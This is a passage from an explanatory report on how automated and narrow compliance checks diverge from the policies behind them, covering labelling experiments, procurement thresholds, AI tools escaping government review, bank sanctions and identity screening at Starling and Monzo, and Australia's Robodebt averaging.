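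For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or short texts and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people judged each item without seeing the rule. They answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. Another twenty read the rule, decided whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

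People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. For meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63 per cent.

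People who saw the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the study's 12 individual features. Small differences add up when any one feature is enough for a violation. Suppose people report each of three unrelated features in 10 per cent of cases when the question is purely factual, and in 7 per cent when they know the rule. The share of cases with at least one reported feature then falls from 27 to 20 per cent.

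Extra context does not fully explain why people who saw the rule answered differently. They also knew the setting, and a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. The researchers therefore ran a third version, in which people learned the setting but not the rule. These people's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations, and for meals and dogs the added context made no significant difference. Asking for the verdict before or after the list of features also made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

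Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a factual error. They did not test this interpretation. Nobody in the experiment faced a penalty over a dog photograph, so the gap between verdicts and descriptions might be larger or smaller where the consequences are real.

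The researchers trained image and text models on each kind of label, then tested how well the models predicted people's direct judgements of violation. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the forum comments, using labels from people who had judged whether the rule was broken improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model with factual labels improved it by 2.1 per cent. The results for comments varied a good deal, so that comparison is less certain than the overall pattern.

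In an approval system, this kind of error would mostly cause wrong refusals, because every feature in the study counted against the item. Many approval checks instead look for features that count in a case's favour, such as a fire door or a handrail. If people report those too readily as well, the error would cause wrong approvals, but the study did not test this.

Which method an organisation should prefer depends on what it wants from the check. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as correct because the software is supposed to reproduce people's judgements. But if inspectors give a factory the benefit of every doubt when the hospital group asks whether it has violated the group's labour code, the group might do better to ask only what they saw. It is a mistake to collect one kind of answer and use it as the other without checking how much they differ. Balagopalan and colleagues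 strongly suspect that developers routinely do this, but found too little public information about labelling to prove it.

### Would better drafting remove the problem?

A lawyer might object that the expense policy was simply badly written. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines "computable laws", which automatic procedures can enforce. Such laws should be logically perfect and unambiguous, but the paper shows that some are not, using a regulation on road transport as an example. It rewrites fragments of the regulation in formal logic and proposes criteria for drafting future laws.

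Careful encoding can help too. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, discusses work on French tax law in which the code follows the statute clause by clause and is meant to reach the same results in the same way. A lawyer can then compare each piece of the program with the clause it came from, which is much harder when a programmer has rearranged the law for convenience.

Someone could resolve much of the ambiguity in the expense policy in an afternoon. A new version could define a meal as everything one person eats and drinks between 5 p.m. and midnight, including tax and tips, name an exchange rate, set the limit at exactly £40.00 and send any claim without a legible total to a manager. This would remove most of the disagreements over units, boundaries and missing data, and someone with authority over the policy would have made the decisions. Similarly, if a traffic law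 defined what counts as a single offence and stated a tolerance, the number of tickets would vary much less. Shay and colleagues recommend a written specification and rigorous testing for this reason.

The employer can replace "reasonable" and "working away from home" with a £40 cap and a hotel booking, so that the policy matches the software word for word. But this turns the translation gap into a proxy gap. The engineer at her sister's house still cannot claim her dinner and the employer still pays for the beer, and both outcomes now follow the written policy.

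Some legal scholars would therefore automate only laws with predictable rules and formulas, such as tax law, and leave out criminal law, which requires someone to judge culpability. This would avoid the worst cases, but tax law also requires judgement. Harry Surden, who moderated the session on the speeding experiment, pointed out that the tax preparation program TurboTax involves many judgements and design decisions, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. Albiston and colleagues note that the ambiguity in payroll tax software comes from constantly changing legal language and differences between jurisdictions, and that domain experts can help developers deal with it.

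Better drafting would probably help less with the labelling problem. The codes that Balagopalan and colleagues wrote were already short and simple, and the gap still appeared. A more exact definition might narrow it, and they call for experiments on how much the subjectivity of a feature matters. A weight limit could replace "large dog", for instance, but then nobody could apply the rule from a photograph.

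Automating a rule also removes discretion, which is a loss even if the wording is perfect. Any written rule fits some cases badly. A police officer or judge can respond to the case in front of them, but software cannot, because people have to make all its contextual decisions in advance, as Hartzog and colleagues point out. For example, a driver who speeds up briefly to get out of an ambulance's way has broken the limit by any definition, but most officers would let her go.

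Many laws also rest on an unstated assumption that officials will be lenient. In an interview about the speeding experiment, Hartzog distinguished between "law on the books and law on the street". If police ignore anything under 60 on a road with a limit of 50, the limit in practice is 60. Software that issues a ticket at 51 applies the same text but imposes a much stricter rule. Legislators could write the old tolerance into the law, but they would first have to find out what it was, and it probably varied with the weather, the traffic and the officer. Approval policies may rest on the opposite assumption. Whoever exempted orders under £10,000 from review may have assumed that the clerk typing them in would still notice a strange one.

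Hartzog and colleagues accept that consistent automated decisions can reduce bias, but they propose that anyone who automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency and human choice in another. For example, if cameras detect every offence, people could still decide which ones to punish. Their argument concerns a state punishing its citizens, where letting some offences go may do less harm than catching every one. It applies less well to a buyer approving orders, where a missed violation may mean another year of work for people who cannot get their passports back.

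## How do narrow checks go wrong in procurement?

Procurement, the buying of goods and services by organisations, provides unusually good evidence on narrow checks because governments publish records of much of what they buy. Approvals commonly depend on the contract's value, the bid price and the supplier's certificates. Most of the evidence is about checks people did by hand, but purchasing software checks the same few facts and relies on the same people to supply them.

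### Orders just below a limit

At the hospital group, orders under £10,000 need no review. A stores manager whose order comes to £10,300 can avoid a review by leaving out a few aprons. He may see nothing wrong with this, since the review takes a week and the wards need the uniforms.

When many buyers adjust their orders to stay under a limit, orders pile up just below it and become scarce just above it, which economists call bunching. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, looked for bunching after a July 2006 reform of Czech procurement law. Until then, public bodies had to let any company bid for most larger contracts. The reform let officials choose which companies to invite, as long as they invited at least five and the contract's anticipated value, which the officials estimated themselves, was below a new limit.

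The method and detailed figures appear in an earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), and the published figures may differ somewhat. The data cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Palguta and Pertold grouped the contracts by how far their value was from the limit, in bands 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500) wide. Large contracts are rarer than small ones, so the number per band normally falls gradually as value rises. Palguta and Pertold fitted a smooth curve to these numbers, leaving out the three bands just below the limit, where they suspected manipulation. They used the curve to estimate how many contracts those three bands would have contained without the limit. For construction, the estimate was roughly 62 per band, and the three bands together contained 581 more contracts than estimated.

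This method can mislead if the limit is a round number, because people tend to choose round estimates anyway. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared the same bands before and after the reform. This comparison showed less bunching, but the amount was still substantial.

The timing also suggests that the limit was the cause. In 2005 there was no statistically clear surplus of contracts just below the future limits. A surplus appeared in 2006 for goods and services, and in 2007 for construction, where contracts take longer to prepare. Construction prices then rose. If public bodies had simply needed many projects of about that size, the peak would have moved up with prices, but in 2010 it was still at the legal limit. The surplus totalled 1,364 contracts, about 11 per cent of those awarded through the new procedure.

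Officials may have had respectable reasons for keeping contracts below the limit. Inviting a few known firms saves time, and an official might use that freedom to pick the best one. He might also just want less work, or want to give the contract to an ally. To look for favouritism, Palguta and Pertold studied firms with bearer shares, which Czech law allowed at the time. These shares belong to whoever holds the paper, so nobody can trace the firm's owners. After the reform, such an anonymous firm was about three times as likely as before to win a construction contract just below the limit. The final price relative to the official estimate was also higher when an anonymous firm won than when a traceable firm won a contract of similar estimated value.

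| | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts above the predicted number, just below the limit | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| Rise after the reform in contracts in the band nearest the limit | 156% | 182% | 113% |
| Rise in the share won by anonymous firms just below the limit | about 3 percentage points | just over 1 point | no clear change |
| Extra price when an anonymous firm won | 8.9 percentage points | 6.3 points | no clear change |

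There is no obvious reason why a firm with hidden owners would build a better road, so the price difference suggests favouritism. But the threefold increase was from a low base and amounts to 3 percentage points. The great majority of contracts just below the limit still went to firms with known owners, and Palguta and Pertold cannot tell how many of those contracts had an innocent explanation.

As Goodhart's law predicts, the anticipated value became a worse guide to a contract's size once it determined how much competition the contract had to face. This is drift, although it set in within months. It led to a proxy gap, because a value just below the limit no longer meant that the contract needed less scrutiny. Some of it was probably also rule-breaking. Czech law required the estimate to approximate the real cost, so an official who knowingly wrote down too low a figure broke the law. One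 who made the project smaller did not, but the distribution of contract values looks the same in both cases.

Officials applied the Czech limit, but software that only compares an order's total with a limit has the same weakness, and it won't flag a third £9,900 order in a month. How much a better check could catch depends on how people get under the limit. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025), a study of Colombia, distinguishes between shifting, in which officials reduce the value of a contract, and splitting, in which they divide it into several. Software could add up the related orders that splitting leaves in the records, but shifting leaves only one order, which looks like any other.

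Bunching also undermines an obvious test of whether a limit is in the right place. An organisation might compare orders just below the limit with orders just above it, assuming they are alike except for the review. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design. If buyers can choose which side of the limit an order falls on, the orders are not alike, and any difference in how they turn out may be due more to the buyers than to the review.

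The defence of such limits is that full competition is expensive. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) estimates that the average procedure under EU rules, which cover only larger contracts, cost about €43,200 in 2019–2024. That is about 1 per cent of the average contract's value, but far more than an £8,200 order of uniforms is worth. Czech legislators also tried to keep some competition by requiring officials to invite five firms, but this could achieve little where the official who wanted a particular winner also chose the other four.

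### AI systems that escape review

Relying on a value limit also means assuming that cheap purchases cannot do much harm. This is roughly true of aprons, but much less true of software that helps police decide which neighbourhoods to patrol.

*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans Police Department used predictive software from the company Palantir to decide where to send officers. The public learned of this in 2018. Civil rights groups warned that the tool might be racially biased. Palantir had donated the software, and because the city did not treat gifts like purchases, the arrangement did not trigger the usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council. Key officials and council members did not know that it existed.

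This was a proxy gap. According to Johnson and colleagues, the purchasing rules used spending as a sign of which acquisitions mattered, and a gift costs nothing, so nobody had to evade the rules. Automating them would not have helped, because approval software runs when somebody enters a purchase, and nobody enters a gift. The council never had the chance to refuse the donated software, though we can't know whether it would have.

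Johnson and colleagues also interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found several other ways around formal review. Employees can buy cheap AI tools with a government purchasing card, get them through a partnership with a university, or use free ones such as ChatGPT. Vendors also add AI features to products that a city already uses, sometimes without telling anyone. Many of the employees considered competitive tendering slow and cumbersome. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most guidance on buying AI responsibly concentrates on formal tenders, and so does not apply to most of the AI that governments acquire. Nineteen interviews are good evidence that these routes exist, but not that governments acquire most of their AI through them.

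*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) examines two lists of questions for agencies to work through before they acquire an AI system. One is a Canadian government directive and the other comes from the World Economic Forum. Officials from Canada, Brazil and Singapore who had seen the checklists in use described loopholes. One city had hired a vendor to film parking in a neighbourhood with a history of over-policing and to analyse the recordings with AI. The project covered a single city square, which kept its price below the limit for full review. Pilot projects are small by definition, so they easily fall below such limits, even when the system on trial would later affect a whole city.

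Some systems escaped the checks for reasons other than price. One agency bought software to help caseworkers evaluate welfare claims, and the product turned out to use AI to decide which claims the caseworkers saw first. Nobody had thought of AI when the purchase began, so the special questions about AI were never asked. If the policy was meant to cover every AI system the agency bought, this is closer to a translation gap, because the process looked for AI only at the start. If a vendor instead adds AI to a product that the buyer approved years ago, the result is drift.

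Systems that an agency builds itself do not go through procurement. A government attorney told Zick and colleagues that this was a significant obstacle to using the World Economic Forum's checklist in Brazil, where the public sector develops most of its AI products in-house. A purchasing checklist applies only when an agency buys something, which is a poor proxy for whether the agency is about to use something risky.

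Some governments try to solve this by requiring closer review of "high-risk" systems, regardless of price. But the agency that wants the system often reports the facts that determine its risk level, and a higher level means more work for that agency. One official in charge of AI procurement told Zick and colleagues that the question agencies asked him most was whether a system was risky enough to need the extra review. Other agencies did not know the checklists existed. Software could enforce the requirement on every form but would still depend on somebody ticking the right box.

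These exemptions have sensible reasons behind them. Agencies often turn to AI because they are short of staff and money, and a long review could cost more than a small tool saves. A cheap pilot lets an agency find out whether a product works before committing to it. Building a system in-house is often cheaper, and it avoids the problem of a vendor who understands the product far better than the buyer. These are good arguments for a short review, but they don't justify using price to decide which systems get one. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues describe have their IT staff review every software acquisition, whatever it costs.

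### The lowest price

In the simplest kind of tender, the buyer sets minimum requirements and gives the contract to the cheapest bidder who meets them. This works well for printer paper, but in a tender for a school meals service, bidders get no credit for exceeding the minimum or for offering anything the buyer left out of the requirements.

The European Union has been trying to move public buyers away from choosing on price alone. It reformed its procurement rules in 2014, partly to encourage buyers to consider the environment, social aims and innovation. A buyer can choose the "most economically advantageous tender", which may take quality into account as well as price. The reform was also meant to simplify procedures and help smaller firms win contracts.

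The European Court of Auditors' *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) compares these aims with data on contracts above the EU's value thresholds from 2011 to 2021. It found that most contracts in every member state still went to the lowest bid. In eight countries the share was more than 80 per cent in 2021, and in most countries it had grown over the decade. Buyers were following the rules, because the reform allowed them to look beyond price but did not require it. This leaves a proxy gap, since the lowest price does not show whether public money serves social and environmental aims.

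At the same time, the average number of companies competing for a contract fell from 5.7 in 2011 to 3.2 in 2021. The share of procedures with a single bidder rose from 23.5 to 41.8 per cent. In 2021 that share was above half in Cyprus, Poland and Slovenia, and below a fifth only in Finland, Malta and Sweden. More than half of the officials who answered a survey for the audit said that long administrative procedures deterred companies from bidding.

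The two trends make each other worse. A rule that favours the lowest bid relies on the other bids to show what a reasonable price is. When only one company bids, its offer is the lowest whatever it charges, and the buyer can only accept it or cancel the procedure. This is an example of drift, because a check that made sense with six bidders tests almost nothing with one.

The effect on prices is uncertain. The European Court of Auditors found that neither the European Commission nor the EU's statistical office monitored what public bodies paid, so nobody could work out the cost of weaker competition. The Commission has since estimated that each additional bid lowers the contract price by 2.5 per cent on average. At that rate, losing two and a half bidders per contract would have raised prices by about 6 per cent. But the second bid probably lowers the price much more than the sixth, so the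 loss is likely concentrated in contracts with a single bidder.

Newer figures look less alarming but are hard to compare with the older ones. The European Commission's *Access to public procurement (Germany)*, a page on its Single Market Scoreboard, compares Germany in 2024 with a "typical" EU country, meaning the one in the middle of the ranking. In the typical country, 28 per cent of procedures had a single bidder and 54 per cent went to the cheapest bid. The German figures were 20 and 56 per cent. The older figure of 41.8 per cent covers all procedures in the EU, so the gap between it and 28 per cent does not show that competition has recovered.

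The evaluation's figures also differ on how far buyers moved towards price. They show that 63 per cent of awards went to the most economically advantageous tender in 2017–2024, down from 70 per cent in 2006–2010. That is difficult to reconcile with the finding that the lowest bid won most contracts in every member state, so the European Court of Auditors and the European Commission must be counting differently. Their figures differ even more for contracts awarded without any call for bids. The Court's figure is 15.8 per cent of procedures in 2021, while the Commission's is an EU average of 3.44 per cent for its later period.

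The European Commission attributes the fall from 70 to 63 per cent to changes in what public bodies bought rather than how they chose it. Suppose buyers look beyond price in 90 per cent of building contracts and 40 per cent of supply contracts. If 60 of every 100 contracts are for building, the overall share is 70 per cent. If building later accounts for only 46 of every 100, the share would drop to 63 per cent even though no buyer has changed its habits. The Commission adds that the use of criteria other than price has been increasing since a low point in 2017 and is more common in larger contracts. This is a fair defence against the charge that the reform made things worse, but a roughly stable share is a weak result for a reform meant to make things better.

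Judging bids on price also makes decisions easier to check. A losing bidder can verify that another bid was cheaper, but she has to take the buyer's word that it was better. In countries where officials favour their friends, this may matter more than getting a somewhat better product. The aims of the reform can also conflict, and the European Court of Auditors warns that some of them may reduce competition. In its reply, the European Commission (2023) welcomed the audit and said that it was already addressing the problems, for instance through guidance. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission has since announced a new public procurement act in its 2026 work programme. A Commission text for such a regulation would normally require buyers to weigh quality as well as price.

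These figures describe awards by public bodies and do not show how many of those bodies used software to choose. Automation would probably strengthen the preference for price, because sorting bids by price takes one line of code, while judging quality requires someone who can describe what good quality looks like. In many member states, published notices have also become more likely to omit the award criteria, the length of the contract or the weight given to price. A program checking whether buyers looked beyond price would therefore often lack the data it needed.

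### Declarations and certificates

A buyer can see the value and price of an order for itself, but it usually has to rely on what others say about whether a supplier pays its taxes or protects its data.

The easiest approach is to take the supplier's word for it, at least at first. In EU tenders, companies can use a form called the European Single Procurement Document to declare that they meet conditions such as having paid their taxes and having no criminal convictions. Only the winner then has to provide evidence. The form is meant to spare companies and buyers paperwork, and in principle a false declaration from a losing bidder does no harm. Software can run this first stage safely, since it only has to check that the boxes are ticked. The check goes wrong if the same test is used again at the award stage and nobody asks for the evidence. The European Commission found that the form did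 not meet its aims, but this was because burdens remained, not because companies lied on it.

For more serious risks, buyers want an outsider to inspect the supplier. The US Department of Defense does this through a large scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw, 2026) describes the scheme and summarises a 2025 audit of it by the department's Inspector General. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. Where the information is critical to national security, an independent assessor must examine the contractor before it can receive the contract. The department hired a non-profit, the Cyber AB, to decide who may act as an assessor. To become an assessor, a firm must satisfy 12 prerequisites, including qualified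 staff, internal quality controls and signed agreements.

The Inspector General's team examined 11 of the authorised assessors. Their files contained solid evidence for 10 of the 12 prerequisites, but the Cyber AB and the department had not verified all 12 before authorising the assessors. Two assessors had not signed the required background agreement and code of professional conduct. For four, nobody had confirmed that the person leading quality control held the necessary certifications. In some cases, there was no formal assurance that the assessment team included both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, as the policy required. The team attributed these lapses partly to the lack of a formal process for checking that each prerequisite had been met.

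This is a clear translation gap. Between four and six of the 11 assessors had unsigned agreements, unconfirmed certifications or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. That is high for a scheme whose whole purpose is assurance, though 11 files are too few to give a reliable rate.

The audit is weaker evidence of actual harm. The four quality control leads may all have been qualified, even though nobody confirmed it, and nothing in Shaw's summary indicates that an assessor passed a contractor with poor security. The prerequisites are proxies for competence, so a firm could meet all 12 and still do careless work, or be missing a signature and still be excellent.

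Staff made these mistakes, but software later in the process would repeat them. Suppose the department's contracting system refuses any bidder without a current certificate. It finds the certificate, checks the date and perhaps checks that the assessor is on the authorised list. It performs these checks correctly, but the list is wrong, and the system cannot detect the error because the missing confirmation sits in a file at another organisation. A longer chain of organisations between the buyer and the supplier's actual security creates more places for an omission like this, and each organisation can truthfully say that the one before it had given its approval.

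The consequences may fall on contractors who had no part in the mistake. Contractors that misrepresent their compliance to the US government can face heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. Shaw warns that relying on a badly vetted assessor might count as reckless disregard, so she advises contractors to check that their assessors were properly vetted.

The department agreed with parts of the audit and accepted several of the ten recommendations in principle, though some remained open. The requirement for certificates took effect in November 2025, when there were few authorised assessors and companies were booking months ahead. A slower authorisation process would have made the shortage worse, which may explain why nobody insisted on the last two documents, although Shaw does not say so. The scheme is easy to defend, because the obvious alternative is to let contractors vouch for their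 own security.

Complete paperwork can still be misleading. Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways of satisfying the text of the World Economic Forum's AI checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks involved a vendor reading a requirement as narrowly as possible. For instance, a vendor could avoid a transparency requirement by claiming that its program for scoring the severity of cancers is too complex to explain. Often a much simpler program would be just as accurate, but a purchasing officer without technical knowledge would not know to ask for one.

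Zick and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Canadian directive, which requires tests for unintended bias in the data. Suppose a vendor sells a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The vendor tests it on 1,000 black and 1,000 white offenders and accurately reports that it was right about 800 people in each group. But the 200 errors among black offenders might all be people wrongly labelled dangerous, while the 200 among white offenders might all be people wrongly labelled safe. The report could still pass for the test that the directive requires, leaving the buyer with apparent evidence that the program treats both groups alike when it doesn't.

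This is a proxy gap, and automating the check would widen it if the software only looked for a file with the right title. The Harvard exercise was a brainstorm, so it shows what vendors could do, not how often they do it. Zick and colleagues think the checklists are useful, and their own review found only a few blind spots. They compare the checklists to those pilots use before take-off, which make flying safer because pilots already know how to fly.

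## How do narrow checks go wrong in compliance?

Compliance is the work of keeping an organisation and its customers within the law. Software does more of the checking here than in the procurement cases, and a serious failure can lead to an official investigation. Investigators can demand internal documents, so their reports set out what a policy required, what the software tested and how long the two differed. At two British app-based banks, Starling and Monzo, narrow checks let in customers the banks had meant to keep out. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite error, demanding money from people who did not owe it.

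### Starling's 39 names

Governments use financial sanctions to cut particular people and companies off from their money, usually for foreign policy or national security reasons. The UK Treasury publishes their names in its Consolidated List, and breaking UK sanctions is a crime. Banks therefore use software to compare their customers with the list. If a customer's details are similar enough to an entry, the software raises an alert, and an employee checks whether the customer is the listed person or just has a similar name.

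The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, fined Starling £28,959,426 in September 2024, partly because the bank's sanctions screening had hardly worked. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling's policy was to screen customers and transactions against lists from the UK, the EU, the UN and the US Treasury. But from 20 July 2017 its software compared individual customers only with people on the UK's Consolidated List who had UK citizenship or residency. It therefore checked against only 39 of the 3,088 people listed, or about 1.3 per cent.

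Suppose a businessman is on the sanctions list with an address in Moscow. He moves to London and applies to Starling under his own name, with his own passport. The software never compares him with his entry, because it only checks entries linked to the UK. That setting makes some sense for a bank whose customers live in Britain, but it relies on the government knowing where sanctioned people live now, which they have good reason to hide. At least one person on the list did open an account.

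In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff began a full review of its sanctions screening. On 30 January they found that the software had raised no alert about any individual customer since 1 July 2022. Seven months without an alert should have looked odd at a bank with about 3.5 million customers, since screening by name normally produces many false alarms. But Starling kept no figures on how many alerts its software raised. It also had no record of anyone testing the settings, either when the system went live or later.

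Starling corrected the settings by 10 February and ran its 3.5 million current customers through the screen again. By 24 February this look-back had raised about 48,000 alerts, which shows how much checking Starling had missed. Most of the alerts were probably for people whose names were similar to those of sanctioned people, and the FCA doesn't report how many were true matches.

It is less clear when the bank first knew how narrow its screening was. The FCA told Starling in a letter of 11 March 2021 that it was screening only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, and that this contradicted its policy. The letter also noted that Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person if the authorities had missed his move to Britain. So somebody at the bank knew about the limit in 2021 and was prepared to defend it, yet the FCA describes the same limit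 as a misconfiguration that the bank identified almost two years later, and does not explain how both accounts can be true. Perhaps the people who accepted the risk had never counted the names, since "people with links to the UK" sounds like a much larger group than 39.

The letter also asked Starling to make its policy match its practice and to consider screening against more lists. Rewriting the policy alone would have removed the mismatch, but the businessman from Moscow could still have opened his account.

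Other parts of Starling's screening had not kept up with the bank's growth. It compared existing customers with the list once every 14 days, an interval set when it was much smaller. If the government sanctioned a customer the day after a screening, that customer could use their account for almost two weeks before the next one. Starling also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and did not screen all international payments. This mattered little in 2017, when it received 385 payments from abroad, but in 2023 it received more than a million. A later review of nearly four million past payments raised 795,712 alerts and identified potential sanctions breaches.

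The narrow setting stayed in place for five and a half years. Starling grew from about 43,000 customers to about 3.6 million in that period, so the setting exposed the bank to far more risk at the end than at the beginning.

### Why Monzo stopped checking addresses

Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), which fined the bank £21,091,300, describes two identity checks for new personal customers. In one, Monzo compared a selfie video with a photograph of an official identity document, both sent by the applicant. In the other, it compared the applicant's name, date of birth and home address with credit reference agencies' records.

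Monzo then stopped requiring the address check, in "late 2018" or "early 2019" (the FCA gives both dates). Until Monzo brought the check back in July 2020, its systems only required the address to have a UK postcode. Applicants gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. Others used PO boxes or put a UK postcode on a foreign address. Some applied with a UK address and soon afterwards ordered a replacement card to another country.

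Monzo made the change because it had found that about 20 per cent of its existing current account customers had failed the address check at some point, and it concluded that a failure was not a reliable sign of criminal tendencies. Yet 47 per cent of the customers it then considered higher-risk had failed it.

If 20 of every 1,000 customers are higher-risk, then at Monzo's rates 200 of the 1,000 fail the check, including about 9 who are higher-risk. The other 11 or so are among the 800 who pass. A customer who fails is more than three times as likely to be higher-risk as one who passes, but a bank that turned away everyone who failed would lose 191 ordinary customers to stop 9 higher-risk ones. Many of the 191 may just have moved house recently or never borrowed money. Monzo was right that the check was a poor basis for refusing customers, although these figures suggest it was a fair reason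 to look more closely at those who failed.

Monzo mistakenly judged the address check only as a way of catching criminals. It also needed the check to find out whether customers lived in the UK, and had no other process for verifying this after dropping it. The change undermined Monzo's own policy, although the FCA says it did not go against the official guidance on money-laundering rules at the time.

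In May 2020, Monzo had to tell the FCA how many of its customers were based in the UK. Under its own policy, all of them should have been, but the bank doubted that they were and attached an explanation to its report. Monzo later accepted that it could not confirm that all its customers were UK-based.

Monzo also made the gap easier to exploit. For most of the period, its website advertised that it did not verify addresses, so bad applicants did not have to learn this for themselves, as they did in the thousand-application example. Monzo also let new customers make payments before their card arrived in the post. Waiting for the card would have served as a crude address check, because an applicant who falsely gave Buckingham Palace as their address would not receive it. By the end of the period, Monzo was concerned that the missing check had affected how many customers it accepted who intended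 to commit financial crime.

Monzo wanted people to be able to open an account with little "friction", so it kept the initial checks light and relied on its transaction monitoring software to pick up suspicious payments later. But it did not ask customers about their occupation or what they wanted the account for, so it had little idea which payments were unusual. A £9,000 transfer, for example, might be routine for a builder but very strange for a student.

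The people who reviewed the software's alerts had the same problem. In the first half of 2019, 45 per cent of alerts ended as "undecided", meaning the reviewer saw something unusual but couldn't say clearly why it was suspicious. An outside expert whom the FCA had required Monzo to appoint later examined 30 cases that staff had not escalated, and disagreed with the outcome in 14. Thirty cases are too few for a precise error rate, but enough to show that the staff's reviews were not reliable either.

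A selfie that matches a passport is good evidence of who an applicant is, but not of whether a bank should want them as a customer. In August 2018 Monzo checked a random sample of 69,685 customers against the fraud database of Cifas, a service through which British firms share information about suspected fraud. About 8.7 per cent matched, or some 6,000 people, a high rate by Cifas's standards. Monzo did not add a Cifas check to its account opening until July 2020, and until then it gave every new personal customer a default rating of "No Identified Risk". The FCA thinks this approach seemed appropriate at first but became inadequate as the bank added products and customers. On that view it was another case of drift, although the match rate suggests that the approach was already doubtful near the start.

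### Two bans on high-risk accounts

Monzo and Starling each agreed with the FCA to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while they repaired their controls. Monzo's ban began on 5 August 2020 and Starling's on 17 September 2021. Each ban came with a list of about 20 characteristics and activities that made a customer high-risk. The banks could not yet manage the risk these customers presented, though the customers were not necessarily criminals.

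Starling and Monzo both broke their bans thousands of times, although a single prohibition with a detailed list should be easier to automate than a vague policy. Starling opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers whom its ban excluded. Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of its ban. It opened 26,325 of these for high-risk customers and the other 6,714 without steps or records that the ban required before accepting a customer.

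Starling hired consultants to find out why. They reported that nobody had told the engineers who changed the bank's systems about the ban or how serious a breach would be. Suppose an engineer receives a request to stop new applications from people with a certain characteristic. The ban also covers existing customers who want a second account, but the request doesn't mention them. An engineer who knew about the ban might ask about them, while one who had seen only the request would probably build what it described.

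Nobody else was well placed to notice, because Starling's senior managers had different ideas about which of them was responsible for the ban, and its internal auditors did not hear of it until late 2022. In July 2022, the bank discovered that one control had not updated correctly, which had allowed 294 customers it had removed over financial crime concerns to open new accounts. Starling fixed this within a day and started looking for other breaches. By December, its compliance staff had found thousands. Breaches fell sharply after the bank introduced automated daily controls in 2023, but it did not report a month without any until April 2024.

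Monzo at times failed to apply some of its new controls to applications already in progress when the ban began, to accounts it reopened, and to customers under 18. These lapses, together with cases in which it ran the controls on incorrect information, affected 167,444 accounts. Monzo estimates that it may have accepted 34,262 high-risk customers as a result. Some of them also appear in its count of breaches, so adding the two figures would count those customers twice.

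A law firm that reviewed Monzo's breaches found that some key employees did not know about the ban either. Some of the staff responsible for testing did not realise that the controls had to meet its terms. A tester who does not know this can only confirm that the software does what the engineer intended, which does not help if the engineer misunderstood the requirement. The law firm also thought that Monzo should have asked the FCA earlier about unclear wording instead of relying on its own interpretation.

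The FCA treated the failings at both banks as negligent or inadvertent, and Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised. Money seems an unlikely motive at Starling, because the FCA put the bank's direct benefit from the excluded customers at £900,000, compared with revenue of £452.8 million in 2023. However, the consultants found that reports to Starling's committees sometimes focused on how to reduce or remove the ban rather than on whether it was working.

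### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australians on income support have to report what they earn each fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they receive. Some report too little. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began using an automated system to find these people and recover the overpayments.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the scheme worked. The department obtained a person's annual employment income figure from the tax office. Its software divided this by 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. It demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

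For example, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. She reports this truthfully.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings she reports to the department | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
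| Earnings she seems to have hidden | None | A$1,000 |

Averaging assigns half of her wages to the months when she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real rules differed). If she had earned the averaged A$1,000 each fortnight, her benefit would have been A$450 lower. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of A$5,850, though she was entitled to all the benefits she received.

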